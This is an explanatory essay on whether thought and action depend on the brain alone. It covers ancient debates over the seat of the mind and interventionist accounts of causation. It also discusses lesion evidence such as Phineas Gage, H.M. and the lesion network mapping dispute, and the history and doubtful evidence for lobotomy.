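# Brain and body in explanations of human action and ability

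## What it means to separate the brain from the body

People often describe the brain as the seat of the mind and the body as what carries out its orders. Philosophers have argued over this picture since antiquity, and much of the modern evidence comes from neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage alters thought and behaviour. One problem is that the picture conflates a claim about where thinking happens with a claim about why people succeed or fail at what they try to do.

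Suppose a woman finds a boulder across a path and can't move it by pushing. She finds a long iron bar, wedges one end under the boulder, rests the bar on a smaller stone and leans on the free end, and the boulder rolls into the ditch. She had to think of using the bar, her arms and weight supplied the force, and the bar increased that force enough to move the boulder (a later section gives the arithmetic). If the idea, her arms or the bar had been missing, the boulder would have stayed where it was. Yet people readily credit her intelligence with moving the boulder, and almost never her body.

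### How the brain became the seat of the mind

The seat of the mind here means the organ that thought, feeling and decision most directly depend on. Gross (1995) recounts in *Aristotle on the Brain* that the Egyptians, Babylonians and Indians all considered this organ to be the heart. Alcmaeon, who worked in the fifth century BCE in Croton, in what is now southern Italy, was the first writer to argue that it was the brain. He dissected the eye and believed that the optic nerves were paths that carry light to the brain.

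The best-known early statement comes from *On the Sacred Disease*, a treatise on epilepsy in the collection of Greek medical writings attributed to Hippocrates. In the translation on Perseus, an online library of classical texts, the unknown physician who wrote it traces joy, grief, knowledge, moral judgement and madness to the brain alone. Anyone who cuts open the head of an epileptic goat, he writes, will find the brain wet and foul-smelling, and he concludes that a disease, not a god, does the harm. He also argues that the diaphragm and the heart have no part in understanding. In his account, the diaphragm throbs with sudden joy or sorrow only because it is thin, and the heart contracts because vessels run to it from the whole body.

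A few chapters later in the Perseus text, the physician gives almost the whole popular picture when he writes that the eyes, ears, tongue and feet carry out what the brain thinks. People who quote that line tend to leave out the one beside it, where he says that air supplies the brain with its sense. He believed that breath goes to the brain first, leaves its finest part there, and only then passes to the rest of the body. The brain he describes rules the body but depends on air from outside, and a south wind can upset it.

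Aristotle disagreed, for understandable reasons. In *On the Parts of Animals*, he wrote that the heart is the first organ to form in the embryo and the first to move. He argued that because parts without blood feel nothing, the part that first holds blood should be the source of sensation. He also noted that the heart lies near the centre of the body, within reach of everything else. The brain, he thought, has no more feeling than any of the excretions, so it cannot cause sensation in the rest of the animal. He believed that it cools the heart.

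Aristotle was right that the brain does not feel. Brain tissue has no pain receptors, and surgeons can operate on it while the patient is awake. But he was wrong to infer that sensation does not depend on the brain, because an organ can make feeling possible without feeling anything when touched. Gross thinks Aristotle made this mistake because he did not treat patients. Alcmaeon and the Hippocratic writers practised medicine and reasoned from the sick and injured, whereas Aristotle dissected 49 kinds of animal, most of them cold-blooded, and apparently never a human being. Gross also notes that, contrary to the usual account, Aristotle placed sensation and movement in the heart but not reasoning or memory. He treated those as activities of the whole organism rather than of any one organ, a view that still has defenders.

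The dispute over the heart and the brain was still unsettled in the second century CE, when Galen, a Greek physician working in Rome, tried to settle it by experimenting on a live pig. Several of his demonstrations have since merged into one famous story. *History of the recurrent laryngeal nerve* (Kaplan, Salti and colleagues, 2009) gives a version in which Galen cut a nerve that runs from the brain down towards the heart and back up to the voice box, and the pig stopped squealing. The pig may not have gone completely silent, since cutting or squeezing the nerves of the voice box left a hoarse noise like snoring, according to Bubb in *Claire Bubb looks at one aspect of dissection in the ancient world*. Galen's showpiece demonstration instead used the nerves that work the muscles between the ribs. His assistants threaded a string under each nerve and tied it in a slipknot. When they pulled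 the knots tight, the pig went silent but could still move everything else, and when they loosened them, it squealed again.

This is a good experiment because the return of the squeal rules out shock or loss of blood as the explanation, and the pig's other movements show that the knots had not simply disabled it. The voice therefore depends on something that travels along those nerves. Berrey (2023) goes further and takes Galen's work on the voice to show that the brain was "the source of volition and conscious command". The silence alone cannot show this, because as far as the audience could tell, the pig might still have been trying to squeal. Someone who believed that commands come from the heart could say that the command starts in the chest, passes through the brain and stops at the knot. In another version that Bubb describes, the dissector silenced the animal by cutting the muscles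 between the ribs instead, and nobody concluded that the will was located in those muscles.

Galen also put his case as a syllogism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Galen* (2016) reproduces: the ruling part of the soul is where the nerves have their source; the nerves have their source in the brain; so the ruling part is in the brain. Galen could check the second premise by dissection. The first premise is the one in dispute, and it is neither observable nor true by definition. To support it, he relied on a definition he thought his opponents shared, that the ruling part is the source of perception and voluntary movement. If they accept that definition, his spinal cord experiments, in which tying the cord took away an animal's speech and mobility, bear much more directly on the question.

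But the definition also narrows what Galen proved. He put anger in the heart and appetite in the liver, using arguments that he himself ranked lower. *Galen's ideas on neurological function* gives a similar division, with cognition and memory in the brain and emotion and personality in the body as a whole, or perhaps in the heart and liver. So Galen, who is credited with locating the mind in the brain, located only part of it there. He was also fiercely partisan in this dispute. *Fighting with the Heart of a Beast* (Salas, 2014) examines his boast that he kept a bone from an elephant's heart on his desk, although elephants have no such bone.

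### The brain and its connections

The cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain, a few millimetres thick. The frontal lobes lie behind the forehead and matter especially for planning, self-restraint and starting movements. The spinal cord runs from the base of the brain down inside the backbone. Motor nerves carry signals outwards to the muscles, and sensory nerves carry signals inwards from the skin, joints, muscles and organs. Galen already knew the difference, though he thought he could tell the two apart by touch because sensory nerves were soft and motor nerves were hard.

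When the woman leans on the bar, signals travel from her cortex down the spinal cord and out along motor nerves, and her muscles contract. Signals also travel the other way at the same time. Nerves in her palms signal that the bar is starting to slip, and she shifts her grip before she has put this into words. Glands also send signals by releasing hormones, chemicals that travel in the blood. Adrenaline from the glands above her kidneys speeds up her heart as she strains. Blood also brings the brain oxygen and sugar, and she would faint within seconds if the flow stopped. A few movements do not need the brain. For example, a circuit in the spinal cord makes a hand jerk back from a hot pan.

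### Four senses of "separate"

Calling the brain separable from the body means claiming that it could continue without the body, or that someone could explain what it does without referring to the body. This covers at least four different claims, and a person can accept one while rejecting another.

The test of physical separation is whether the brain keeps working when it is cut off from the rest of the body. An ordinary brain stops working within minutes for lack of blood. But a machine might supply the blood, so anyone who applies the test has to say whether "the body" means the flesh itself or only what the flesh supplies.

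The test for causal separation is whether changing one thing would alter or eliminate another. If it would, the second causally depends on the first. For example, a fever or two days without food might have kept the woman from thinking of the bar. Whether thought depends on the body varies with the part of the body and the mental ability in question. Losing a toe would not affect her arithmetic, but very low blood sugar would. The claim that thought depends on the body is therefore too vague to assess unless it specifies the part and the ability.

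Constitutive separation is harder to define. To constitute a process is to be part of it rather than to cause it from outside. A violinist's bowing is part of her playing, while the breakfast that gave her the strength for it is only a cause. Suppose the woman gives the bar a few small shoves to feel which way the boulder rocks before she commits her weight. The shoves might be part of working the problem out, or they might only provide information for her brain to work on. One test is whether another source could supply the same information and leave the thinking unchanged. If so, the shoves were a cause, but if some of the thinking itself would be missing, they were part of it. Stopping the shoves may spoil the result in either case, so a simple experiment will not settle the question.

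This matters for embodied cognition, a research programme which holds that the body outside the brain shapes thinking or is part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* (2011) defines the field by the body's "significant causal or physically constitutive role", and these two roles are different. One of its examples is gesture, which helps people process language as they speak. This is evidence that gesture affects thinking, but it takes further argument to show that gesture is part of thinking. Even René Descartes, the most famous defender of a non-physical mind, denied that his mind merely sat in his body "like a pilot in a ship", so showing that thought depends on the body in some way refutes almost no one. The useful claims are more specific, such as what the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro calls the separability thesis, that a humanlike mind could exist in a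 very different body.

Explanatory separation means that someone can answer a question about an action by holding the body fixed and leaving it out of the explanation. Suppose the woman's brother, who was just as strong and stood beside the same iron bar, had given up and gone home. We could explain why she succeeded and he failed by saying that she thought of the lever and he did not. That is a good explanation even though it does not mention her arms, without which she could have done nothing.

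Sometimes what a person is doing depends on facts outside her brain. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker gives the example of a signature. A person signing her name might be paying a bill, giving an autograph or witnessing a will, and her neurons may well fire the same way each time. A materialist can fairly doubt that they would, since her intentions differ and the difference ought to show up somewhere in her brain. But whether the paper is a will is not a fact about her brain. Similarly, when the woman shifted the rock, she was clearing a path partly because there was a path.

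### What if it had been different?

How can the arms be a cause of her success if a good explanation leaves them out? The philosopher James Woodward has an account of causal explanation that helps here. To explain something, argues Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, is to show what it depends on, by giving information that answers questions of the form "what if things had been different?" His example is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. Its strength is

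E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge on each unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant of nature. Double the charge and the field doubles; double the distance and it halves. The formula also shows what makes no difference. It has no term for the metal, so copper and iron wires with the same charge and shape give the same field.

A falling barometer predicts a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both, but moving the barometer's needle would not start a storm. Woodward therefore tests for causation by asking what would happen to the outcome if what he calls an intervention changed the suspected cause. An intervention affects the outcome only through that cause, if at all, and is not correlated with the outcome's other causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes such a change as "surgical" and gives a case that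 falls short, in which patients given a drug get better because treatment encourages them, while the drug itself does nothing. An intervention does not require a person, so an illness or an accident can qualify if it is selective enough. Galen's slipknots come close to the ideal. Cutting the spinal cord is a cruder intervention because it disables every muscle the cord supplies below the cut.

In the boulder example, the boulder would stay put if the woman had a short stick instead of the bar, if her arms were much weaker, or if a shout from the road distracted her before she had the idea. The bar, her arms and the idea are therefore all causes of her success, while the colour of her coat is not. Real interventions on people seldom change only one thing. Six months of weight training would strengthen the woman's arms, but it might also make her more willing to tackle boulders, and then it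 would be unclear which change caused her success.

People credit her intelligence because they compare her with her brother, who had the arms and the bar but not the idea. If they compared her with herself last week, when she had the idea but no bar, the bar would make the difference. If they compared her with herself with a broken wrist, her arms would. People overlook whatever stays the same across a comparison, but it is still a cause. A causal claim is about what would happen if a factor changed, whether or not it changed in the cases someone chose to compare.

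The problem of selection is the question of how causes differ, if at all, from mere background conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* lists it among the questions on which philosophers disagree. Knobe, in *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, ties how people pick out causes to their value judgements about the background. If he is right, ingenuity may get the credit for the boulder partly because people admire ingenuity. The saying that thought and not strength holds people back could mean that people differ more in their ideas than in their muscles, or that a better idea would gain them more than a stronger arm would. Both could be true without making the arm any less of a cause.

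### Dualism and materialism

So far the question has been about the brain and the body, which are both physical. Dualists and materialists disagree about how the mind relates to the brain. Substance dualism is the view that the mind is a non-physical thing that interacts with the brain. For a dualist, the woman's decision to fetch the bar takes place in her mind, which then acts on her brain and through it on her arms. Materialism is the view that the mind is entirely physical. For a materialist, her decision is a physical process. Most materialists would look for that process in her brain, and some would say it extends to the rest of her body.

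## What brain injuries show about thought and action

People with brain damage provide much of the reason for looking for decisions in the brain. A lesion is damage to a limited region of the brain, usually from a stroke, a wound, a tumour or surgery. In Woodward's terms, a lesion can serve as an intervention, though usually an imprecise one. A stroke, for example, cuts off blood to whatever tissue the blocked vessel supplies, and that tissue may have several unrelated functions.

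### From a lesion to a function

Suppose a woman could read before her stroke but can't now. This suggests that her reading depended on something the stroke destroyed, but a neuropsychologist first has to rule out other explanations, such as poor eyesight, drugs or exhaustion. It helps to test patients whose strokes damaged other parts of the brain, because they have also been ill, frightened and in hospital. If they can still read, illness alone does not explain her difficulty.

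Giving one patient two tests also helps. After a stroke, Ann recognises only 20 of 50 famous faces but still reads 46 of 50 words. Healthy people her age score about 45 and 47. Losing one ability while keeping another is called a single dissociation. It suggests that the stroke damaged something needed for recognising faces but not for reading words. But recognising faces may just be harder, in the same way that a man with a bad back can carry a shopping bag but not lift a piano because the piano puts more strain on the same muscles.

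Now add a second patient, Ben, who has the opposite problem.

| | Faces recognised (of 50) | Words read (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 45 | 47 |
| Ann | 20 | 46 |
| Ben | 44 | 18 |

Ann's and Ben's results together form a double dissociation. Suppose that both tests draw on one capacity, and that having more of it never lowers a score. Then Ben must have more of it than Ann, because he recognises more faces, and Ann must have more of it than Ben, because she reads more words. Both can't be true, even if one test is harder than the other. The tests must therefore depend on at least two things that can vary separately.

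That conclusion is modest, but it still assumes that Ben was not always a poor reader and that the opposite pair is not a coincidence. A researcher who tests hundreds of patients will find a few such pairs by chance. The two abilities may also share a great deal, since faces and words both require eyesight, and the table doesn't show which parts of the brain either ability depends on.

### Gage, H.M. and EVR

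Phineas Gage was the foreman of a railway gang in Vermont. In September 1848 he was packing gunpowder into a rock when the powder exploded and drove an iron bar, about a metre long and 6 kg in weight, through his left cheek and out of the top of his head. *Phineas Gage's great legacy* (Teles, 2020) recounts that he spoke within a few minutes and rode to his lodgings in an ox cart. His doctor, John Harlow, wrote that Gage had kept his memory and strength but had become rude, unwilling to take advice and unable to stick to a plan. Harlow published the full description only in 1868, after Gage's death.

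Later writers portrayed Gage as a drifter who never worked properly again. Teles repeats that he could no longer hold a steady job, but also describes his work as a long-distance driver in Chile, which took planning and concentration. Teles thinks Gage's personality changes wore off after about four years. The driving job is some evidence for that, although Gage could have driven well and still been rude.

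Gage's case is also poor evidence about which tissue matters, because nobody performed an autopsy on his brain. Researchers have had to estimate the damage from his skull and from scans of other people's brains. Infection also left him semi-comatose for more than two weeks and may have destroyed tissue well away from the path of the bar. The case does support the conclusion that a man can lose much of the front of his brain and keep his speech, memory and strength while his conduct changes.

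*Forensic psychiatric analysis of organic personality disorders after craniocerebral injury* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,027 people whom forensic doctors in Shanghai assessed after traffic accidents. Of those with damage to the frontal or temporal lobes, 52.7% were diagnosed with a personality disorder, compared with 11.0% of the rest. Some of these people may have had reasons to exaggerate their symptoms, and a crash bad enough to damage those lobes probably did other harm too. Nearly half of those with such damage had no personality disorder, so a lesion there does not determine what someone will be like.

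The case of the patient H.M. gives much firmer evidence about location, because the surgeon knew roughly what he had taken out. In 1953 William Scoville removed the inner parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to treat H.M.'s severe epilepsy. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that H.M. could no longer retain memories of new events. His intelligence had not suffered, as his IQ score was 112, compared with 104 before the operation.

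Milner later asked H.M. to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand and the paper only in a mirror. He became much better at it over three days, though each day he had no memory of having tried it before. On its own, this single dissociation could mean only that tracing a star is easier to learn than remembering a conversation. But patients in the early stages of Huntington's disease, which damages structures deep in the brain, tend to have the reverse problem, learning such skills badly and remembering events comparatively well. H.M.'s skill depended on other parts of his brain and was not stored in his hands.

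In 1985 the neuropsychologist Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a successful accountant, called EVR, who changed after surgeons removed a tumour along with tissue from the lower and inner parts of his frontal lobes. He had no trouble with memory and still scored well above average on intelligence tests. But he went bankrupt in a business venture he had been warned against, could not keep a job, and sometimes spent hours deciding where to have dinner.

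*Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* (Bahia, Takada and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar case. At nine, the patient pushed an iron bar into a sawmill pulley, and the bar spun back and struck him on the head. As an adult he had an IQ of 109 and passed a card-sorting task in which the rule changes without warning, a standard test of frontal lobe function. But he had punched his teenage son in front of the boy's friends for little reason. He told women he was a widower, then gave them the number of the home he shared with his wife. He kept his job at a public office only because his bosses put up with him and his family stepped in.

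He felt guilty about what he did and partly understood it, but could not stop himself. Bahia and colleagues suggest that his injury had harmed quick, emotional control of behaviour more than moral reasoning. That is hard to establish from one man, especially since brain surgery at 18 made his symptoms worse. But cases like his and EVR's cast doubt on the saying that thought holds people back, because it treats thought as one thing. An examiner tells the patient the goal, the rules and when to start, whereas outside the examining room EVR had to supply all of these himself.

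### Lesions that disturb action

A person with akinetic mutism is awake but hardly moves or speaks, even though paralysis isn't the cause. Neurologists usually describe this as a loss of the motivation or will to act, and they call a milder form abulia. By contrast, someone with hemiparesis, a weakness down one side of the body that often follows a stroke, tries to lift an arm and can't.

Together, the two conditions are close to a double dissociation between wanting to move and being able to move. When a stroke causes hemiparesis, the damage is in the brain and the muscles of the arm are healthy. Much of what people think of as carrying out an order therefore also depends on the brain, although the popular picture puts the wanting in the brain and the moving in the body.

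According to *Alien limb in the corticobasal syndrome*, a patient with alien limb syndrome has a limb, usually an arm, that moves in a way that looks purposeful but does not match what the patient reports intending. It may reach out and grasp things, float upwards or interfere with what the other hand is doing. Some patients are surprised or frustrated, some do not notice, and some deny that the limb is theirs.

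Schaefer, Heinze and Galazky (2010), in *Alien Hand Syndrome*, scanned the brain of one such patient, who had a degenerative disease. The motor cortex, which sends movement signals towards the spinal cord, was active whether she moved the hand deliberately or it moved against her wishes. The main difference was that the right inferior frontal gyrus, a fold low on the side of the frontal lobe, was more active during the unwanted movements. So a person's brain can produce a movement she did not intend, using much of the usual machinery. It is unclear how far this holds for other patients. *A Critical Review of Alien Limb-Related Phenomena* finds that the few scanning studies contradict one another and looked at quite different movements.

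The lesions that cause these syndromes occur in many parts of the brain, which makes it hard to locate the will in any one region. In *Lesion Network Localization of Free Will* (2018), Darby, Joutsa and colleagues proposed that the scattered lesions belong to common networks. They studied volition, which they defined as the desire to act, and agency, the sense of being responsible for one's action. Despite the paper's title, they did not test whether people have free will.

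One study examined published cases of stroke, 28 with akinetic mutism or abulia and 50 with alien limb. In the akinetic mutism group, 29% of the lesions involved the globus pallidus and 25% the thalamus, both deep in the brain. Only 21% involved the anterior cingulate cortex, a strip on the inner surface of the frontal lobe.

Darby and colleagues traced each lesion from its published image onto a standard brain map. For each lesion, they then searched scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest for regions where activity rose and fell together with activity at the lesion's location, or did the opposite. Researchers call this relationship functional connectivity. The team mapped the connected regions for each patient, then compared the maps to see where they overlapped.

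All 28 akinetic mutism lesions were connected to the anterior cingulate. Of the 50 alien limb lesions, 45 were connected to the precuneus, an area on the inner surface of the brain towards the back. To check whether any lesion that disrupts movement would show the same connections, Darby and colleagues compared the akinetic mutism lesions with 25 that had caused hemiparesis, or weakness on one side of the body. They compared the alien limb lesions with 39 that had caused hemichorea, in which one side of the body jerks involuntarily but patients, they say, still feel responsible for the movements. In both comparisons, the connection was stronger in the group with disturbed volition or agency.

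The researchers also examined 16 sites where electrical or magnetic stimulation had altered people's sense of willing or controlling an action. Fifteen of them fell within a common network that closely matched the networks identified from the lesions. Stimulation is a useful check because it changes the brain differently from a stroke.

The study's labels for these disorders are less certain than its numerical results. Darby and colleagues admit that someone with akinetic mutism might lack the motivation to move, or might be unable to choose a movement or to start it. They also concede that the agency comparison could be reversed. A patient who disowns a movement he did not intend is arguably right, and the patient who feels responsible for an involuntary jerk has the disordered sense of agency. Their entry criterion for disturbed volition is also puzzling, because it describes patients who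 move or speak spontaneously but do not move on command. Such people hardly seem to have lost all will to act.

### The dispute over lesion network mapping

Since 2015, researchers have published more than 200 papers that use this method, known as lesion network mapping. Then van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, argued that it gives much the same map whatever the symptom. They reduced its basic steps to one formula:

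map = Σ(M × C)

M is a table of which regions each patient has lost, and C is a table of how strongly each region connects with every other in healthy people. Multiplying M by C selects the rows of C for the damaged regions, and the sum adds those rows together. C barely changes from study to study because researchers tend to use data from the same healthy brains.

Suppose a brain has only four regions. A hub connects to each of the other three, P, Q and R, with strength 0.6, while those three connect to one another with strength only 0.1. A map for each symptom scores every undamaged region by adding up the strengths of its connections to the damaged ones. Patients with one symptom have lesions in P and Q, so the hub scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and R scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Patients with a second symptom have lesions in Q and R, so the hub again scores 1.2 and P scores 0.2. Both maps peak at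 the hub, although the symptoms are unrelated and no patient has damage there.

Real brains have far more regions, but van den Heuvel and colleagues found the same tendency. With 20 to 25 scattered lesions, the map already looks much like the sum of all the rows in C. The researchers moved the alien limb lesions from the 2018 study to random places a thousand times, and the resulting maps typically correlated at 0.75 with the original. With completely random locations, the typical correlation was 0.84. The anterior cingulate is among the areas that appear repeatedly in published maps, for conditions as different as migraine and addiction.

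Darby and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They pointed out that their spot in the precuneus has relatively few connections, and that comparing two groups of lesions should cancel any bias towards hubs. It does in the four-region brain, where subtracting one map from the other leaves zero at the hub. Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox at Harvard, who both use the method heavily (Fox helped develop it), similarly argue that the critics left out the comparisons that make the method work. Voyles Askham (2026) reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that Siddiqi and Fox reanalysed their data and concluded that the maps do differ between conditions. Van den Heuvel replied that extra tests can't fix a method that draws every map from a single table of connections.

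The comparison answers the simple version of the hub objection, but it can't fully support the conclusion drawn from it in the 2018 study. Any two groups of lesions in different places will tend to have different connections, so finding such a difference does not show that it explains why only one group of patients disowns a limb.

A correlation of 0.84 also leaves about 30% of the variation in a map unexplained, and the disagreement is partly about whether that remainder contains anything useful. Van den Heuvel and colleagues think it is mostly noise. They found that nine general features of the connection table accounted for an average of 93% of the variation in the maps they could test. František Váša of King's College London told Voyles Askham that the critique had not ruled out that the maps contain some information about particular conditions.

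The most useful reply so far is a stricter test, described in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers moved each set of lesions around the brain at random 10,000 times, keeping their sizes, shapes and overlap. They retained only regions that were linked to the real lesions more often than to the random ones. The hippocampus passed this test for amnesia, as expected from H.M.'s case, and the visual cortex passed for visual problems. No region passed for migraine or for a mixture of lesions from different conditions. So the method can find regions specific to a symptom, but at least one published map fails the stricter test.

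Cui and colleagues included 48 alien limb cases but report no separate map for them, so this test has not yet confirmed the precuneus result. Some evidence for the anterior cingulate's role does not depend on network mapping. Several of the akinetic mutism patients had damage there, and surgeons who made lesions there to treat depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder or chronic pain found that this impaired patients' volition, though less than a stroke does.

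### Remote effects and recovery

Researchers worried about a lesion's effects elsewhere in the brain long before this dispute. In 1994 the neuropsychologist Martha Farah criticised what she called the locality assumption, the idea that damage to one component leaves the others working exactly as before. If that assumption is false, a patient's behaviour can reflect changes in the undamaged components as well as the loss of the damaged one.

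One of Farah's examples concerns patients who can no longer say much about animals but can still describe tools, while others have the opposite problem. This double dissociation can arise without separate stores of knowledge for living things and objects, although it suggests that the brain has them. Farah and the psychologist James McClelland showed this with a simple computer model of a neural network, which had one group of units for what things look like and another for what they do or are used for. Damaging the visual units mostly harmed the model's knowledge of living things, because descriptions of animals rely heavily on appearance, and damaging the other units mostly harmed its knowledge of objects.

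Damage to the visual units even impaired the network's knowledge of what animals do. The units for that information were intact, but they had come to depend on input from the visual units. None of this contradicts the argument about Ann and Ben, since the model does contain two parts that can fail separately, though they are not the two one would infer from the test scores.

In real brains, too, a lesion can disrupt intact regions connected to the damaged area, an effect neurologists call diaschisis. For example, a stroke deep in the brain can cause spatial neglect, in which a patient ignores one side of the world. *Spatial neglect after subcortical stroke may reflect cortico-cortical disconnection* attributes this to lost communication between areas of the cortex, which may be undamaged. A lesion might cause akinetic mutism by disturbing the anterior cingulate from a distance, or volition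 might need the whole network. Darby and colleagues say their data can't distinguish these explanations.

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. Many of these children learn to walk again, and many talk, even without the left hemisphere, which most adults need for language. They usually lose half of their field of vision and the fine use of one hand permanently. By contrast, an adult who loses much of the left hemisphere to a stroke may never speak properly again. The epilepsy may have caused language to shift to the child's healthy hemisphere before the operation, but that would still mean language can move from one hemisphere to the other.

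Adults can also sometimes recover from a loss of will. *The collapse of the wave function as the mediator of free will*, an otherwise speculative paper about quantum physics, cites patients who developed akinetic mutism after surgeons removed the supplementary motor area, a region involved in preparing movements. The patients regained their volition within 11 days to three months. The removed tissue did not grow back, so either another region took over its function or the tissue had never been essential to volition.

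A lesion is therefore evidence that a particular person, with a brain organised in a particular way, needed the damaged tissue to do a particular thing at that time. It does not show that a faculty is located there. Galen silenced his pig by tying nerves between its ribs, although the squeal was not located in those nerves. Brain injuries alone also cannot show that thought depends only on the brain. Nearly everyone in these studies still had a living body, so researchers also have to study people who have lost the use of theirs to find out how much the body matters.

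## What lobotomy changed and what it left

From 1935 until the late 1950s, surgeons treated mental illness in tens of thousands of people by cutting nerve fibres that link the frontal lobes to the rest of the brain. Americans called the operation lobotomy and the British called it leucotomy. Unlike strokes and accidents, which damage the brain more or less at random, the operation damaged these connections deliberately. It left the muscles and sense organs alone, so patients' later behaviour could help show how far a person's conduct depends on the frontal lobes. However, hospitals kept much better records of whether patients went home than of what they did there.

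### The operation and its spread

The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz thought that mentally ill people were dominated by fixed ideas, and that each fixed idea corresponded to a fixed set of connections between brain cells. He reasoned that destroying the connections would get rid of the idea. In late 1935 he began trying this in Lisbon with the surgeon Almeida Lima, who operated because Moniz had gout in his hands. Lima first injected alcohol to destroy white matter, the mass of fibres beneath the cortex. He then switched to a leucotome, a thin instrument that cut out small cores of white matter.

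*The Legacy of Egas Moniz* (Mehta, Vadali and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual account that Moniz got the idea from an experiment in which two disturbed apes became calmer after frontal lobe surgery. The British psychiatrist Ashley Robin disputed this account in *A Controlled Study of Leucotomy*, using Moniz's 1936 book. Robin points out that Moniz had discussed the operation with Lima in 1933, two years before he heard about the apes, and gave them less than half a page in the book. Moniz said he chose the frontal lobes because they were important to mental life, and because surgeons had already operated on them without much harm to their patients' mental life. These two reasons are hard to reconcile, because if the lobes are so important, the earlier surgeons probably hadn't checked carefully for harm.

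Moniz reported that 35% of his first 20 patients recovered completely, 35% improved a little and 30% did not improve, according to Porfyri and Tarantili (2025) in *A historical overview on the rise and downfall of psychosurgery*. In *Prefrontal Leucotomy in the Treatment of Mental Disorders* (1937), Moniz called the operation "always safe" and his patients "well studied". But Robin quotes him as writing that same year that any apathy after surgery might have been there already, since the patients "were not very well known before". If so, nobody could say that the operation had left their personalities unchanged.

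The neurologist Walter Freeman and the neurosurgeon James Watts brought the operation to the United States in 1936. Their first patient, Alice Hammatt, was disoriented, agitated and struggling with language six days after surgery, but they counted her as a success. By 1942 they had operated on 200 people and reported that 63% had improved, 23% had not and 14% had suffered complications, including death. These figures add up to 100%, so a patient who became calmer but also developed seizures was apparently counted in only one category.

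Freeman later adopted a technique from the Italian psychiatrist Amarro Fiamberti. Freeman stunned the patient with an electroshock machine and pushed a tool like an ice pick through the thin bone of the eye socket into the brain. This transorbital method needed no surgeon or operating theatre, and Watts disapproved of it so strongly that he ended the partnership.

Moniz won a Nobel Prize in 1949. Surgeons in England and Wales performed about 1,100 leucotomies a year between 1948 and 1954, according to *Neurosurgery for mental disorder past and present*. *Evolution in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders* attributes the operation's popularity partly to overcrowded asylums and the lack of other treatments. Doctors began using chlorpromazine, the first effective drug for schizophrenia, in 1952, and had largely given up lobotomy by about 1960.

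### How many patients got better

In *Frontal Leukotomy and Related Psychosurgical Procedures in the Era Before Antipsychotics (1935-1954)*, Swayze (1995) found that many early studies claimed considerable benefit for at least a third of patients. In the largest survey, which covered 10,365 people who had the operation in England and Wales, Tooth and Newton classed about 40% as recovered or greatly improved. Results were better for mood disorders than for schizophrenia.

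*The Results in 178 Cases of Prefrontal Leucotomy* (Hare, 1952) describes patients from the Bristol mental hospitals, of whom 133 had schizophrenia and 32 had mood disorders, nearly all chronic depression. Doctors had chosen people who had not responded to other treatments and whom they expected to stay ill. A year after the operation, about 30% were out of hospital, 35% were still there but had improved, 31% were no better and the rest had died. Hare followed the first 100 patients for five years.

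| Patients out of hospital | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia (73 patients) | 16% | 25% | 29% |
| Mood disorders (24 patients) | 46% | 58% | 54% |
| All 100 patients | 25% | 33% | 34% |

We can't tell from this how much the operation helped, because Hare had no comparison group. The operation could have got four in every 100 patients out of hospital, if 30 out of 100 similar patients would have left within five years anyway, or 34, if none would have left without it.

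He might have replied that his patients had almost no chance of recovering on their own. But doctors can be wrong about this, as one of his own cases shows. A patient who had been depressed for nine years improved slightly after the operation and relapsed within months. Seven years later the patient began to improve again, and soon returned home and to the same job. A survey taken after this recovery would have counted the case as a success for leucotomy.

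Among people with schizophrenia, 41% of those who had been ill for less than two years left hospital within a year of the operation, compared with 7% of those who had been ill for more than nine. Hare concluded that it was a mistake to delay surgery. But people who fell ill recently are more likely to recover with or without treatment, so we would expect much the same pattern even if the operation did nothing. In 1938 Freeman and Watts had proposed operating mainly on people for whom every other treatment had failed, but by 1957 Freeman was also warning about the dangers of waiting.

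The choice of patients could also inflate the results. Robin mentions a 1951 list of signs that a patient would do well after the operation, which included being married, having children and having gone to college. All of these might help a patient leave a mental hospital even without the operation.

The timing of the improvements is the best evidence in Hare's paper that the operation had an effect. About 85% of the patients who improved started to do so within a month of surgery, and people who have been ill for years don't usually all get better in the same month. But a patient who has just had brain surgery may be dazed and quiet, and staff on a crowded ward can mistake this for improvement. They were presumably also watching the patients more closely than usual.

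Reported improvement also depends partly on who judges it and by what criteria. Baur (2013), in *Family influence and psychiatric care*, a history of the Devon mental hospitals, notes that the doctors who gave the new physical treatments also judged them, and usually published their findings long before anyone could assess the long-term effects. *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery* reports that 56% of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder recovered or improved markedly after cingulotomy, a later and narrower operation that damages a small area on the inner side of each frontal lobe. When researchers reanalysed the same data with stricter criteria and validated rating scales, the figure fell to 33%.

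Robin ran a study with a control group at Runwell Hospital in Essex, a few years after Hare had thought it was already too late for one. Using past records, he paired 198 patients who had had a lobotomy with 198 who had not, matching them for sex, age on admission and length of stay. Social workers visited patients who had gone home, and Robin searched national files for any who had since entered another mental hospital. The lobotomy patients did not do clearly better than the others.

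This is much stronger evidence than an improvement rate alone, though Robin had no control over which patients doctors had chosen for surgery years before. They may have operated on the most disturbed patients, which would make the operation look less effective than it was. Or they may have passed over the most withdrawn, since they favoured people who still showed some emotional tension, and that would make it look more effective. Uncontrolled studies had found the best results in depression, but Robin could match only 12 pairs of depressed patients, so he could easily have missed a real benefit.

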